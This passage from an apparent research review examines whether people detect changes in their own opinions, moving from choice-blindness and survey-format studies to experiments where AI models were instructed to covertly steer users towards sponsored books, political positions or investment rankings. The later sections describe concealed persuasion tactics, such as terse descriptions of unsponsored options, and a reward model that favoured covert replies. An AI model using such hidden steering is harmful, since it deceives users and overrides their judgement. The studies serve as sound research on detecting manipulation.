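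None of the Argentines in the paper version switched sides, though about five would have if they had switched as often as the Swedes. The two studies measured voting intentions differently, since the Swedes could move a few millimetres along a line while the Argentines had to name a candidate, but that does not explain why no Argentines switched. Some Argentines said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. In Sweden, about half of the voters who held firm cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

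The American experiments also suggest that people can keep their broad loyalties when their apparent views on particular points change. After justifying their supposed open-mindedness, the New York participants still saw as large a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as the comparison group did. Online, each candidate's supporters still favoured that candidate. The shift in Swedish voting intentions therefore looks more like an exception than a typical result.

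### Doubt without detection

People on the Argentine website also rated their confidence in each of the four answers they reviewed, just before being asked whether they wanted to change it. Among those who let both alterations stand, 60% were less confident in the two altered answers than in the two genuine ones. The altered answers were always near the middle of the scale, where people might feel less sure anyway, so the researchers also compared them with genuine answers from the same part of the scale. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the altered answers that people let stand and 80 for the genuine ones.

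Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the data do not establish that. Some people may have consciously doubted an answer but decided that a lukewarm one was not worth correcting. People also asked to change about 7% of the genuine answers, so some apparent detections were probably just changes of mind. Even so, the confidence ratings gave information that the requests for corrections did not. A six-point difference in average confidence could alert a researcher to a problem in a large batch of answers, though it would not identify which answers were affected.

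### Helping people to notice

Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swapped faces immediately if they were looking for swaps. Vogel (2024) tested this in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* and found that people still missed swaps when told to detect them. Having no reason to be suspicious therefore cannot be the only reason people miss them.

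A guided interview helped much more. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with three swaps per person. For two of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way, and people noticed about as rarely as in the original study. The original rate was 20% after researchers excluded every round that followed a person's first detection, since someone who has caught one swap will watch for another. For the remaining swap, the experimenter returned the picture face down and interviewed the participant before revealing it. The experimenter asked what the participant had seen, heard and felt while choosing, and steered them away from general justifications. Participants detected 80% of these swaps.

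This suggests that people often still remember their original choice but that the usual procedure does not bring the memory out. The interview may not be the only reason for the result, however. In the usual procedure, participants give their reasons while looking at the wrong face, which may interfere with their memory of the right one. Keeping the picture face down removes that distraction and might have helped even without skilled questioning. The result also shows only that people could remember which face they had chosen, not that the reasons they described were correct.

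People also notice more swaps when they can check an answer against something other than their memory of giving it. Stille and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants detected about 90% of the changes researchers made to their answers about their own past rule-breaking. Someone who has never stolen anything can tell that an answer saying otherwise is wrong without remembering filling in the form. In Argentina, each side was hardest to fool on the issues it had based its case on: economic policy and social programmes for government supporters, and corruption for opposition supporters.

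### From swapped answers to persuasion

A swap gives a person false feedback about herself by changing the record of what she thinks, and leaves her to draw her own conclusions. A chatbot that persuades her usually changes what she thinks, and may use argument, evidence or flattery to do it. A swap uses none of these, so the detection rates in these experiments do not measure how often people overlook persuasion. A swap should be easier to notice in one way, because she only has to recognise that an answer from a few minutes ago is wrong. To notice persuasion, she would also have to work out what changed her view. But a swap is harder to notice in another way, because people have little reason to distrust their own handwriting but may well expect a chatbot or a salesman to try to influence them.

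The closest parallel would be an AI system that misreports a user's earlier opinion. Suppose the rent-control volunteer tells a chatbot on Monday that she is mildly against the policy. On Friday, the chatbot says that she supports it and asks her why. The results from Sweden suggest that she might accept this, give reasons and feel more favourable towards the policy a week later. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used photographs, paper forms and screens, and a user might trust a chatbot's summary less than what seems to be her own mark.

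The experiments show that people can give sincere, detailed and confident reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson and colleagues found little in the wording to distinguish these from reasons for real choices. The same problem could affect comparisons of AI answers, on which researchers have also tried swaps. A developer might ask paid workers to write down why they preferred one reply, to check that the recorded preference is genuine, but a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the worker made the recorded choice.

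People can have real preferences and still miss a swap. A voter may have a real preference about petrol tax but remember it too poorly to object when a form in her own handwriting shows the opposite. In the experiments on lasting change, between 83% and 88% of the unaltered answers were still on the same side of the scale a week later. People were also more likely to correct a swap when they had felt strongly about the original answer. In their paper on moral opinions, Hall and colleagues pointed out that if anyone who accepts a reversed answer never had a real attitude, then about half of the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They found that conclusion very unattractive.

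## Do people notice that their opinion has changed?

People who fail to notice a swapped answer have lost track of a mark they made minutes earlier, but to notice that a conversation has persuaded them, they have to remember an opinion they may have held weeks ago. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people can be unaware of their own response as well as its cause. Psychologists had already reported cases of people changing their opinion without noticing, which would fit that description.

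### Remembering the old opinion as the new one

In 1970, Daryl Bem and H. Keith McConnell tested an implication of Bem's self-perception theory, that people may retain little trace of an earlier attitude once their behaviour changes. They had students write essays against their own views, which moved the students' attitudes towards the position they had argued. When the students tried to recall what they had thought before writing, they gave answers close to their new attitudes.

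In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman used a conversation instead of an essay. They asked high school students about several social issues, including bussing, which meant taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. About two weeks later, the students discussed bussing in small groups of people who shared their view. One member of each group was secretly working for the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards his position.

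According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, after a discussion changed their views, students who had supported bussing remembered opposing it, and former opponents remembered being much more favourable than they had been. Students who had not joined a discussion recalled their original views correctly, so two weeks of ordinary forgetting cannot explain the errors. The persuaded students also said the discussion had not changed their views much and had, if anything, confirmed what they already thought.

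More recent experiments have measured this recall bias. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked psychology students at an American university to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited back only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the scientific evidence, randomly assigned to either support or oppose their belief. After some memory tests, they rated their belief again and handed in the sheet. Then, on a second sheet, they had to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester.

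The first experiment had 128 participants, who read the text on a screen one sentence at a time. The second had 117, who read it on paper and could take notes. The table shows the averages for students whose text opposed their belief. The researchers reversed the believers' scores, so a low number always means a firm original belief and 5 means unsure.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
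| Original belief | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| Belief after reading | 4.02 | 3.92 |
| Original belief as recalled | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Change that took place | 1.79 | 1.74 |
| Change implied by the recalled belief | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In both experiments, someone relying on the students' memories would have detected only a quarter of the change.

The text caused only part of this change, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, whatever happens in between. Even students whose text supported their belief became slightly less firm, by 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.32 in the second, and in both they remembered their original belief as 0.42 points milder than it was. Compared with a supporting text, an opposing text moved beliefs by about 1.4 points and the memory of the original belief by about 0.9. For every point that the text shifted a belief, the remembered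 starting point shifted by roughly two-thirds of a point in the same direction.

Careful reading did not seem to help students recall their original beliefs. Wolfe and Williams tested how well the students recognised sentences from the text, answered questions about it and listed its evidence. None of these scores predicted how accurate their recall was, though the tests may have been too crude to detect a modest relationship.

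### Forgetting or saving face?

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct a past attitude in two steps. They start from what they think now, then ask themselves whether they have probably changed. Most people assume their opinions are fairly stable, so they conclude that they thought much the same before. This method works well unless someone has just persuaded them to change their mind.

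Alternatively, people may notice the change and hide it. Goethals and Reckman suggested that inconsistency is uncomfortable, which gives people a motive to adjust their memories. People may also want to look consistent to the experimenter. If so, they should recall their old opinion more accurately when they have not yet stated a new one that it could contradict.

Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs after Comprehension of Contentious Scientific Information*, a student research project that Wolfe and Williams helped to run. All 150 people in the analysis read a text that opposed their belief about whether television violence causes real violence. One group then stated their current belief before recalling their old one, as in the spanking experiments. Their beliefs had moved by an average of 2.51 points on the nine-point scale,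 and their memories were wrong by an average of 1.47. A second group recalled their old belief first, and their memories were wrong by 1.98 points, which was no better and, if anything, slightly worse. This result favours a real memory error over an attempt to save face.

In the same study, before a third group stated their current belief, an experimenter told them what they had originally answered, supposedly to check the records. Their opinions changed by an average of only 1.72 points, about a third less than in the other two groups. These participants may have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter who had just read out their old answer, or treated that answer as further evidence of what they thought. Either way, the reminder altered the opinion the researchers were trying to measure, so it is risky to correct people's memories by showing them their earlier answers just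 before asking for new ones.

Memory can also exaggerate change. In a 1984 experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved, although the course had not raised their grades. Ross's theory accounts for this too, because people expect a course to change them and reconstruct a past that fits.

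Wolfe and Williams point to a similar problem in research on polarisation. In several experiments, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue reported that their views had become more extreme. When researchers instead compared ratings taken before and after the reading, they mostly found no such shift.

### Asking people directly whether they moved

Pollsters seldom have ratings from before an event, so they often ask people how it affected their views. In 2017, four women accused Roy Moore, a Republican running for the Senate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct when they were underage. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Of these voters, 29% said more likely, 38% said less likely and 33% said the allegations made no difference. More evangelical Christians said "more likely" than "less likely",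 and commentators were appalled that anyone could like a candidate better because of such allegations.

In *Asking About Attitude Change*, the political scientists Graham and Coppock (2021) think most of these voters meant only that they supported Moore anyway. Graham and Coppock call this kind of question the change format, because it asks directly whether something made the respondent more or less favourable. They found nearly 200 examples in American polls from 2017 and 2018 alone.

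They attribute this to response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one on the form. A diner who enjoyed the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible because the survey offers no other place to complain. Similarly, a voter who is asked how much her support has changed may instead report how strong it is.

If this is right, people should report less change after they have had a chance to state their opinion. Graham and Coppock tested this by asking randomly chosen respondents, just before the change question, how much they supported a politician or policy. The share who reported any change was 10 percentage points lower in this group. It was about 13 points lower among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, but only 2 among independents, who may have had less of a party opinion to express.

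In one test, respondents read a list of what the 2017 tax cuts signed by President Trump contained. In the change format, 58% of Democrats said the list made them less supportive of the law, and 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive. When a similar group of Republicans first stated how much they supported the law, only 30% then said the list had increased their support. The two groups had only 37 and 47 Republicans, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A randomised experiment with the same list found that it had little effect on support for the law in either party.

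### Asking for two opinions instead of one change

Graham and Coppock's alternative is the counterfactual format, a pair of questions that ask for someone's attitude now and what it would have been without the information. To answer a change question, a respondent must work out her present opinion, imagine the opinion she would otherwise have held, and compare them, all in one go. The counterfactual format lets her do the first two separately and leaves the subtraction to the researcher. In terms of the definition of influence as Y(1) − Y(0), the estimate for someone who has seen the information is

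τ̃ = Y(1) − Ỹ(0).

The tilde over the second Y marks the person's own guess. The researchers can also question people who have not seen the information. These respondents first give their actual opinion, Y(0), then read the information and say what they would have answered had they known it. For them the estimate is Ỹ(1) − Y(0). Averaging over both groups gives the overall estimate, which equals the true effect if people guess correctly. In the change format, people say only whether the effect, Y(1) − Y(0), is positive, negative or zero.

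Because Graham and Coppock randomly chose which respondents saw the information first, the first answers also form an ordinary randomised experiment. They used it to check both kinds of question for ten pieces of information that few respondents were likely to know already. They looked at Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons.

One piece of information was that a Democratic colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota, of sexual harassment. In the change format, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The table shows how far it moved support on a seven-point scale, as estimated from the experiment and from the counterfactual questions.

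| | Randomised experiment | Counterfactual format |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Republicans | −2.01 | −1.07 |

The change format would have led a pollster to the wrong conclusion about whose opinion had changed. Democrats gave a conservative Republican little support to begin with, so the accusation could hardly lower it. Republicans did withdraw support, and most of them failed to report it. The counterfactual questions correctly showed that support fell more among Republicans, but they captured only about half of that fall and also showed a drop among Democrats that did not appear in the experiment.

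Across all 20 comparisons, the change format pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment 12 times, slightly worse than a coin toss, and the counterfactual format did so three times. Direction is a harsh test here because several of the effects were close to zero, and chance alone can then give the experiment's own estimate the wrong sign. Comparing sizes is more informative about the counterfactual format. Its estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain in six of the 20 cases.

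*Errata*, a correction note, changes four details of the article but none of its conclusions. The article had stated that in all three cases where the counterfactual format got the sign of the effect wrong, neither the format nor the experiment had found an effect distinguishable from zero. That is true of only two cases. In the third, the answers of Democrats who judged Cornish implied a loss of support clearly different from zero. The other corrections switch two reversed column headings in an appendix table, change the fall among Democrats described above from 14 points to 13, and change a correlation from 0.82 to 0.83.

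That correlation comes from a survey of about 4,000 Americans in late 2019, during the impeachment inquiry into Trump. They rated their support for impeachment, then rated it again while imagining that they had never heard about his pressure on Ukraine. 72% gave the same answer both times, and the average difference was 0.16 on a seven-point scale. Nobody could run an experiment to check these answers, because the news had already reached almost everyone. Graham and Coppock therefore describe the format as a measure of people's beliefs, correct or not, about what caused their opinions.

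### A verdict in the middle of a survey

Researchers later tested both formats against repeated interviews with the same people. The polling company YouGov was interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks when, on 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. About 38% of the panel had already answered in that round, and the other 62% answered afterwards. The researchers could therefore compare people who had backed Trump in an earlier round and who differed mainly in whether they answered before or after the verdict.

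The three methods gave three different answers for these supporters:

- **Change format.** After the verdict, 60.5% said that it had made them much more likely to vote for Trump, and only 2.2% said that it had made them less likely. The researchers calculated that, taken at face value, these answers would mean a gain of about six percentage points.
- **Counterfactual format.** Before the verdict, the survey had asked how people would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and how they would vote if it found him not guilty. About 10% of his supporters said that they would back him only if he was found not guilty, which implied a loss of eight to ten points.
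- **Repeated interviews.** Support was 1.5 points higher among people interviewed after the verdict than among those interviewed before it, a difference well within the range of chance.

The 60% of Trump's supporters who answered "much more likely" cannot all have moved a long way towards someone they already planned to vote for. It is more plausible that most of them were expressing loyalty, as Graham and Coppock's explanation predicts. Their answers are not necessarily false, though. A supporter who was almost certain to vote for Trump might have become completely certain, and a question about voting intention would not register that.

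The methods also measure slightly different things. Before the verdict, people already had some idea of how the trial would end, and their support may have reflected it. Suppose somebody put the chance of a conviction at p. The researchers assume that her support before the verdict was a mixture of the two possibilities:

support before = p × support if guilty + (1 − p) × support if not guilty.

If nothing else changes, a little algebra gives the shift when the guilty verdict arrives:

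shift = (1 − p) × (support if guilty − support if not guilty).

Suppose a conviction would lower her support by 10 points compared with an acquittal, and she thought a conviction was 60% likely. Her support would already have fallen by 6 points before the verdict, so the verdict would lower it by only 4 more. Repeated interviews would measure this 4-point drop. The change format is also meant to measure it, since she is asked to compare her current opinion with her earlier one. The counterfactual questions are meant to measure the full 10 points, because they compare a conviction with an acquittal. So the counterfactual estimate could exceed the change seen in the interviews even if everyone answered perfectly.

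But this difference in definition cannot explain the whole gap. The two quantities should have been nearly the same for Trump supporters in the panel who did not expect a conviction, yet their support did not change either. The researchers also followed people who had said that a guilty verdict would cost Trump their vote. If these people had predicted their own behaviour correctly, their support would have collapsed after the verdict. Their support was already lower just before the verdict, when about 66% of them backed Trump, compared with 94% of those who had promised to support him whatever happened. After the verdict, the gap between the two groups was almost exactly the same.

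These conditional supporters had also switched between supporting Trump and not supporting him in earlier rounds. They seem to have been lukewarm all along and to have used a question about a guilty verdict to express their doubts. The counterfactual format asks for the two opinions separately, but this evidently doesn't remove response substitution entirely. The panel was a hard case for the method, however, because its respondents had to predict their reaction to both verdicts. In Graham and Coppock's usual version, respondents report one real opinion and guess only the other. Almost every American also had a settled view of Trump by 2024. People might change their opinions more easily on a less familiar subject, such as rent control, but it is not known whether they would also be better at predicting those changes.

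### How far off a report can be

A worked example, with invented numbers, brings the sources of error together. A group of volunteers rates its support for rent control at an average of 40 out of 100. They discuss the policy with a chatbot over several weeks, and their average rises to 55. When somebody asks what they thought at the start, their average answer is 50. A randomly chosen comparison group also starts at 40 but talks to the chatbot about recipes. Its average drifts up to 43, perhaps because of news about evictions. Then

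measured influence = (55 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12

recalled change = 55 − 50 = 5.

The volunteers underreport the chatbot's 12-point effect by 7 points, because their memory of where they started has moved most of the way towards their new opinion. Volunteers who correctly remembered starting at 40 would also be wrong, because they would report a change of 15 and credit the chatbot with the 3 points that came from the news. The correct answer to a counterfactual question would be 43, an opinion that perhaps none of them ever held. People who believe they started at 50 are more likely to say something close to 50.

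Volunteers could also overestimate the chatbot's influence. Suppose it had none, so both groups ended at 43. If the volunteers expected such a long discussion to educate them, they might remember starting at 35, just as the students on the study-skills course remembered being worse at studying than they had been. They would then report that the conversations had moved them by 8 points, even though the measured influence was zero.

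People both miss real changes in their opinions and report changes that did not happen. These errors need not cancel out, even in a survey of thousands, because they affect different people. Recall bias hides change in people whose opinions have moved, because they think they always held their current view. Response substitution creates apparent change in people whose opinions have not moved, because they use the question to express a strong opinion they already held. In the Cornish survey, Democrats reported most of the change, although most of the actual change occurred among Republicans. A company that asked users whether its chatbot had altered their politics could likewise get the strongest reports of influence from the people it had influenced least.

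## Do people notice when an AI system steers them?

The experiments on memory and survey questions mostly used short texts, news events and lists of facts. In more recent studies, people talked to AI systems that researchers had instructed to influence them, then answered questions about what they had noticed. Most reported noticing nothing. But the average answers of people who had talked to a biased system often differed from those of people who had not, so some users must have sensed something.

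### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, promised 2,012 American ebook readers a book of their choice from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants looked for one on an ordinary search page or by chatting with one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

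- **Search.** The search page put sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chat.** The assistant displayed sponsored books first but described every book in the catalogue's own words.
- **Persuasive chat.** The researchers told the model to push people strongly towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled chat.** The model again pushed sponsored books, but participants received a warning that it would promote some titles and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
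- **Concealed chat.** The researchers told the model to persuade people subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

Afterwards, participants answered a survey about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes ticked the books the system seemed to favour. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked three books, two of them sponsored, scored 67%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The average score is the "detection accuracy" in the table.

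| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Overall experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.85 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 4.16 |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 4.03 |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 4.08 |

People chose sponsored books about as often with neutral chat as with search, but more than twice as often when the AI was instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3% of the people in the persuasion group reported any bias. Even if all of them chose sponsored books, at least 39% of the group chose one and reported no bias. Some of those people would have picked the same book anyway, and the experiment cannot show which ones.

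Detection accuracy was low mainly because so few people reported bias. Those who did report it usually identified it correctly in the persuasive chat, where an average of 80% of the books they ticked were sponsored, and in the concealed chat, where 68% were. The average was 38% for neutral chat and 24% for search, which is close to guessing.

The survey question seems to have been an imperfect test of noticing. About 60% of participants in the labelled condition reported no bias, although they had been shown a warning and labels. Some probably saw that the assistant was promoting a book but thought the recommendation was fair. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. If so, the 22.3% in the persuasive chat may also leave out people who felt a push but did not call it bias. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage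 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed conditions about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two batches are slightly less reliable.

The models' tactics help explain why so many people reported nothing. In the persuasive chat, models lavishly praised nearly all the sponsored books and described them in 67 more words, on average, than the others. But praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these links may not be causal. Still, they fit Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that people overlook the influence of things that did not happen. Readers can notice gushing praise more easily than they can tell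 that an assistant has undersold a novel they have never read.

### Satisfied customers, before and after the truth

Participants rated the persuasive assistant as highly as the neutral one. The two groups' average ratings of the overall experience differed by 0.004 points on a five-point scale. Their satisfaction scores were 4.16 and 4.19, and their confidence that the book suited them was 3.79 and 3.84, differences well within the range of chance. A company that compared the two assistants only on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the neutral one.

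All four chat groups rated their overall experience higher than the search group did, so people apparently liked chatting whether or not the assistant was trying to persuade them. The paper's main text reports the same pattern for satisfaction, but its detailed results show a reliable advantage over search only for neutral and persuasive chat.

The researchers also offered participants a dollar to give up their book. In each condition, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between conditions. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in neutral chat and by 1.2 points in search.

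This comes close to testing whether people still accept a change after learning how it came about. In the persuasive chat, 26 people gave up a book, about one in six of those who had kept one, while five switched to keeping one. Most people therefore stood by their choice. But a dollar is a small incentive, and a reader who resents being steered may still want the book. The people who changed their minds may also have been reacting to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation. That might be why the drop was just as large among those who had seen labels all along.

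### Writers who felt in full control

AI systems can also influence people who have not asked for a recommendation. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured one side. The suggestions shifted what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards, often without their noticing.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used a similar assistant to study how this happens. Participants wrote a post on the effects of social media on society. Whenever they paused, typically for about two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 suggested how to continue. The researchers had instructed it to be either critical of social media or positive about it. They interviewed 19 writers straight after the task, showing each one a replay of their session that included every suggestion. They also analysed records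 of 1,291 writing sessions.

These interviews met most of Ericsson and Simon's conditions for trustworthy reports. They took place immediately afterwards, covered one specific occasion and presented the original cues again. The writers still did not notice the assistant's influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the writers' work. They often started doing this before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on the ideas in the suggestions. In the larger set of sessions, people who saw suggestions about a topic were much more likely to cover it in their final text, even after the researchers accounted for words accepted directly from the suggestions. Some of this link could run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already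 typed. A writer already moving towards the topic of online bullying might receive a suggestion about it, but might have written about it anyway.

The writers were partly right to feel in control, since they approved everything that stayed on the page. But they never saw the post they would have written alone, which is the Y(0) in the definition of influence. If a survey had asked whether they felt in control, they would have honestly said yes, and their answers would not have revealed the effect. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common this experience is, and a newer model's suggestions might be harder or easier to recognise as one-sided.

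### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A field experiment provides better evidence that users do sense covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American registered voters to use it. In the main experiment, no one's chatbot mentioned politics unprompted for the first four weeks. Then 1,422 people received a version with confidential instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot could raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary version for all eight weeks, and 632 of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

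The covert version had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation starters to everyone's chatbot, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

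The covertly targeted users' opinions had barely moved, but they agreed more strongly than users of the ordinary version that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12), both on five-point scales. On the same kind of scale, they were less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13) and to keep using it (by 0.14). Their trust in the chatbot did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

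These differences are tentative. Velez and colleagues treated the ratings as exploratory, and after they corrected for the number of questions, all four results were only just statistically significant. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

Open persuasion was far easier to notice than covert persuasion. People who had the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn. For covert persuasion, the difference was 0.13, about a twelfth as large. So the covert approach greatly reduced users' sense of being persuaded, but it reduced actual persuasion by nearly as much.

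The book experiment has a similar pattern. Compared with neutral chat, the persuasive assistant raised sponsored choices by 34 points, and the concealed one by 14. Concealment therefore removed about 60% of the effect, and about the same proportion of the gain in detection accuracy, which was 14 points for the persuasive assistant and 6 for the concealed one. In both experiments, hiding the persuasion made it much less effective. But two experiments are too few to establish a rule, and in the field experiment the covert chatbot was weaker partly because many people never saw it raise the subject.

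Velez and colleagues also used a publicly available reward model in a small test of how people who rate answers might score blunt persuasion. For 437 messages where the covert chatbot's reply had mentioned basic income, they generated a second reply under the instructions for open persuasion. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. Only 58% of the open replies mentioned basic income, and the covert reply scored higher in 80% of those pairs. In the other 184 pairs, where only the covert reply mentioned the policy, the average scores did not reliably differ. The reward model apparently gave lower scores for blunt persuasion but not for a brief mention of the policy.

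### Feeling influenced and not minding

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors whether an AI system had changed their own decision, a question the book readers and voters did not have to answer. The investors first ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real market data with the names removed. The evidence could support any order. They then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and presented it as its own judgement.

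The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. One kind matched the model's writing style to the participant's personality. The other tied the model's arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, such as their job, age and household income, but added no new evidence about the companies. A young investor might read that she could wait decades for a new drug to pay off.

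Matching the writing style had no reliable effect, but personalising the arguments did. Among people who received personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not, and they moved closer to the model's ranking. However, when people rated how likely they were to invest in each company, their answers shifted towards the model's ranking by about the same amount whether or not the arguments were personalised.

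People who received personalised arguments also said they had been influenced more, with an average rating of 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46. But they rated the model about the same. They gave the quality of its answers 5.86, compared with 5.92 without personalised arguments, and the correctness of its ranking 5.42, compared with 5.38. The researchers also found no reliable differences in perceived intelligence, likeability, two kinds of trust or willingness to return. For six of the seven ratings, the data rule out a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations, though a modest difference is still possible. The exception was likeability, which may have fallen slightly.

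This is the clearest case in which people's reports of influence moved in the right direction, but the task made accurate reports unusually easy. The screen showed each participant's first ranking beside the model's throughout the conversation, so unlike Wolfe and Williams's students, participants didn't have to remember their earlier opinions. The model also argued openly for one ranking, which made it an obvious possible source of influence.

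Even so, their reports didn't reflect a large difference in how far individuals moved. People whose first ranking was furthest from the model's moved towards it most, partly because they had the most room to move. Yet they didn't report clearly more influence than people who had agreed with the model from the start, and they rated its ranking as less correct. Some of them evidently moved towards advice they still doubted.

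### Learning something and doing something

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined a different self-report, how much people thought they had learned. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate page. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

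Participants also rated how much new information they had learned. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and type of persuasion, reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the increase in support for the petition, but −0.15 with the effect on signing it. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.16.

Each data point is the average for a whole condition, containing hundreds of people, so the high correlations do not mean that a person who reports learning a lot has probably changed her mind. A fact-filled conversation might teach everyone more and persuade more people than an emotional one, yet the people who say they learned most could be those who already agreed. The near-zero correlations with signing are based on only 15 and eight data points, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. In the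 second experiment, the strategies also differed little in their effect on signing.

Other evidence also suggests that changing minds and prompting action are partly separate. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue was the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at getting people to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. A longstanding opponent of facial recognition might sign because a chatbot urged her to, without learning anything new. If a survey asked whether the conversation had changed her view, she would correctly answer no, and the company would not learn that the conversation had changed what she did.

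### What a group can reveal and an individual cannot

Covertly persuaded voters noticed a bias that few book buyers reported. Much of this apparent discrepancy arises because a small difference between two averages can be real even when it is almost useless for judging any one person.

Take the voters' ratings of whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The covertly targeted group's average was d = 0.128 standard deviations higher. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a randomly chosen targeted user gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen ordinary user is

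P = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here P is about 54%, barely better than a coin toss. Real ratings on a five-point scale don't follow a smooth curve, but the approximation shows how much the two groups overlapped.

The averages are much more informative because individual quirks largely cancel out. The typical error in a difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, is about

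√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With the 1,154 targeted and 898 ordinary users who answered, the error is about 0.045, so the observed difference is nearly three times as large. With 50 people in each group, the error would be 0.2 and the same difference would disappear in the noise.

The book experiment also indicates that a complaint is some evidence of steering, but that the lack of one is almost no evidence that steering didn't happen. Suppose half of an online bookshop's customers use the persuasive assistant and half use the neutral one. Out of 1,000 customers in each group, 223 with the persuasive assistant and 107 with the neutral one would report bias. A customer who reports bias would therefore have a 68% chance of having used the persuasive assistant. A customer who reports nothing would still have a 47% chance, close to the 50% the shop would have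 assumed without asking. If the concealed assistant replaced the persuasive one, these chances would be 58% and 49%.

Asking people to name the favoured products made the group comparison more sensitive, because vague suspicion is common even when there is little to suspect, and it is harder to name the right products by luck. In the concealed chat, 14.6% of people reported bias, compared with 10.7% in the neutral chat, a difference that could be due to chance. But people in the concealed chat were also more accurate at identifying the sponsored books, and that difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

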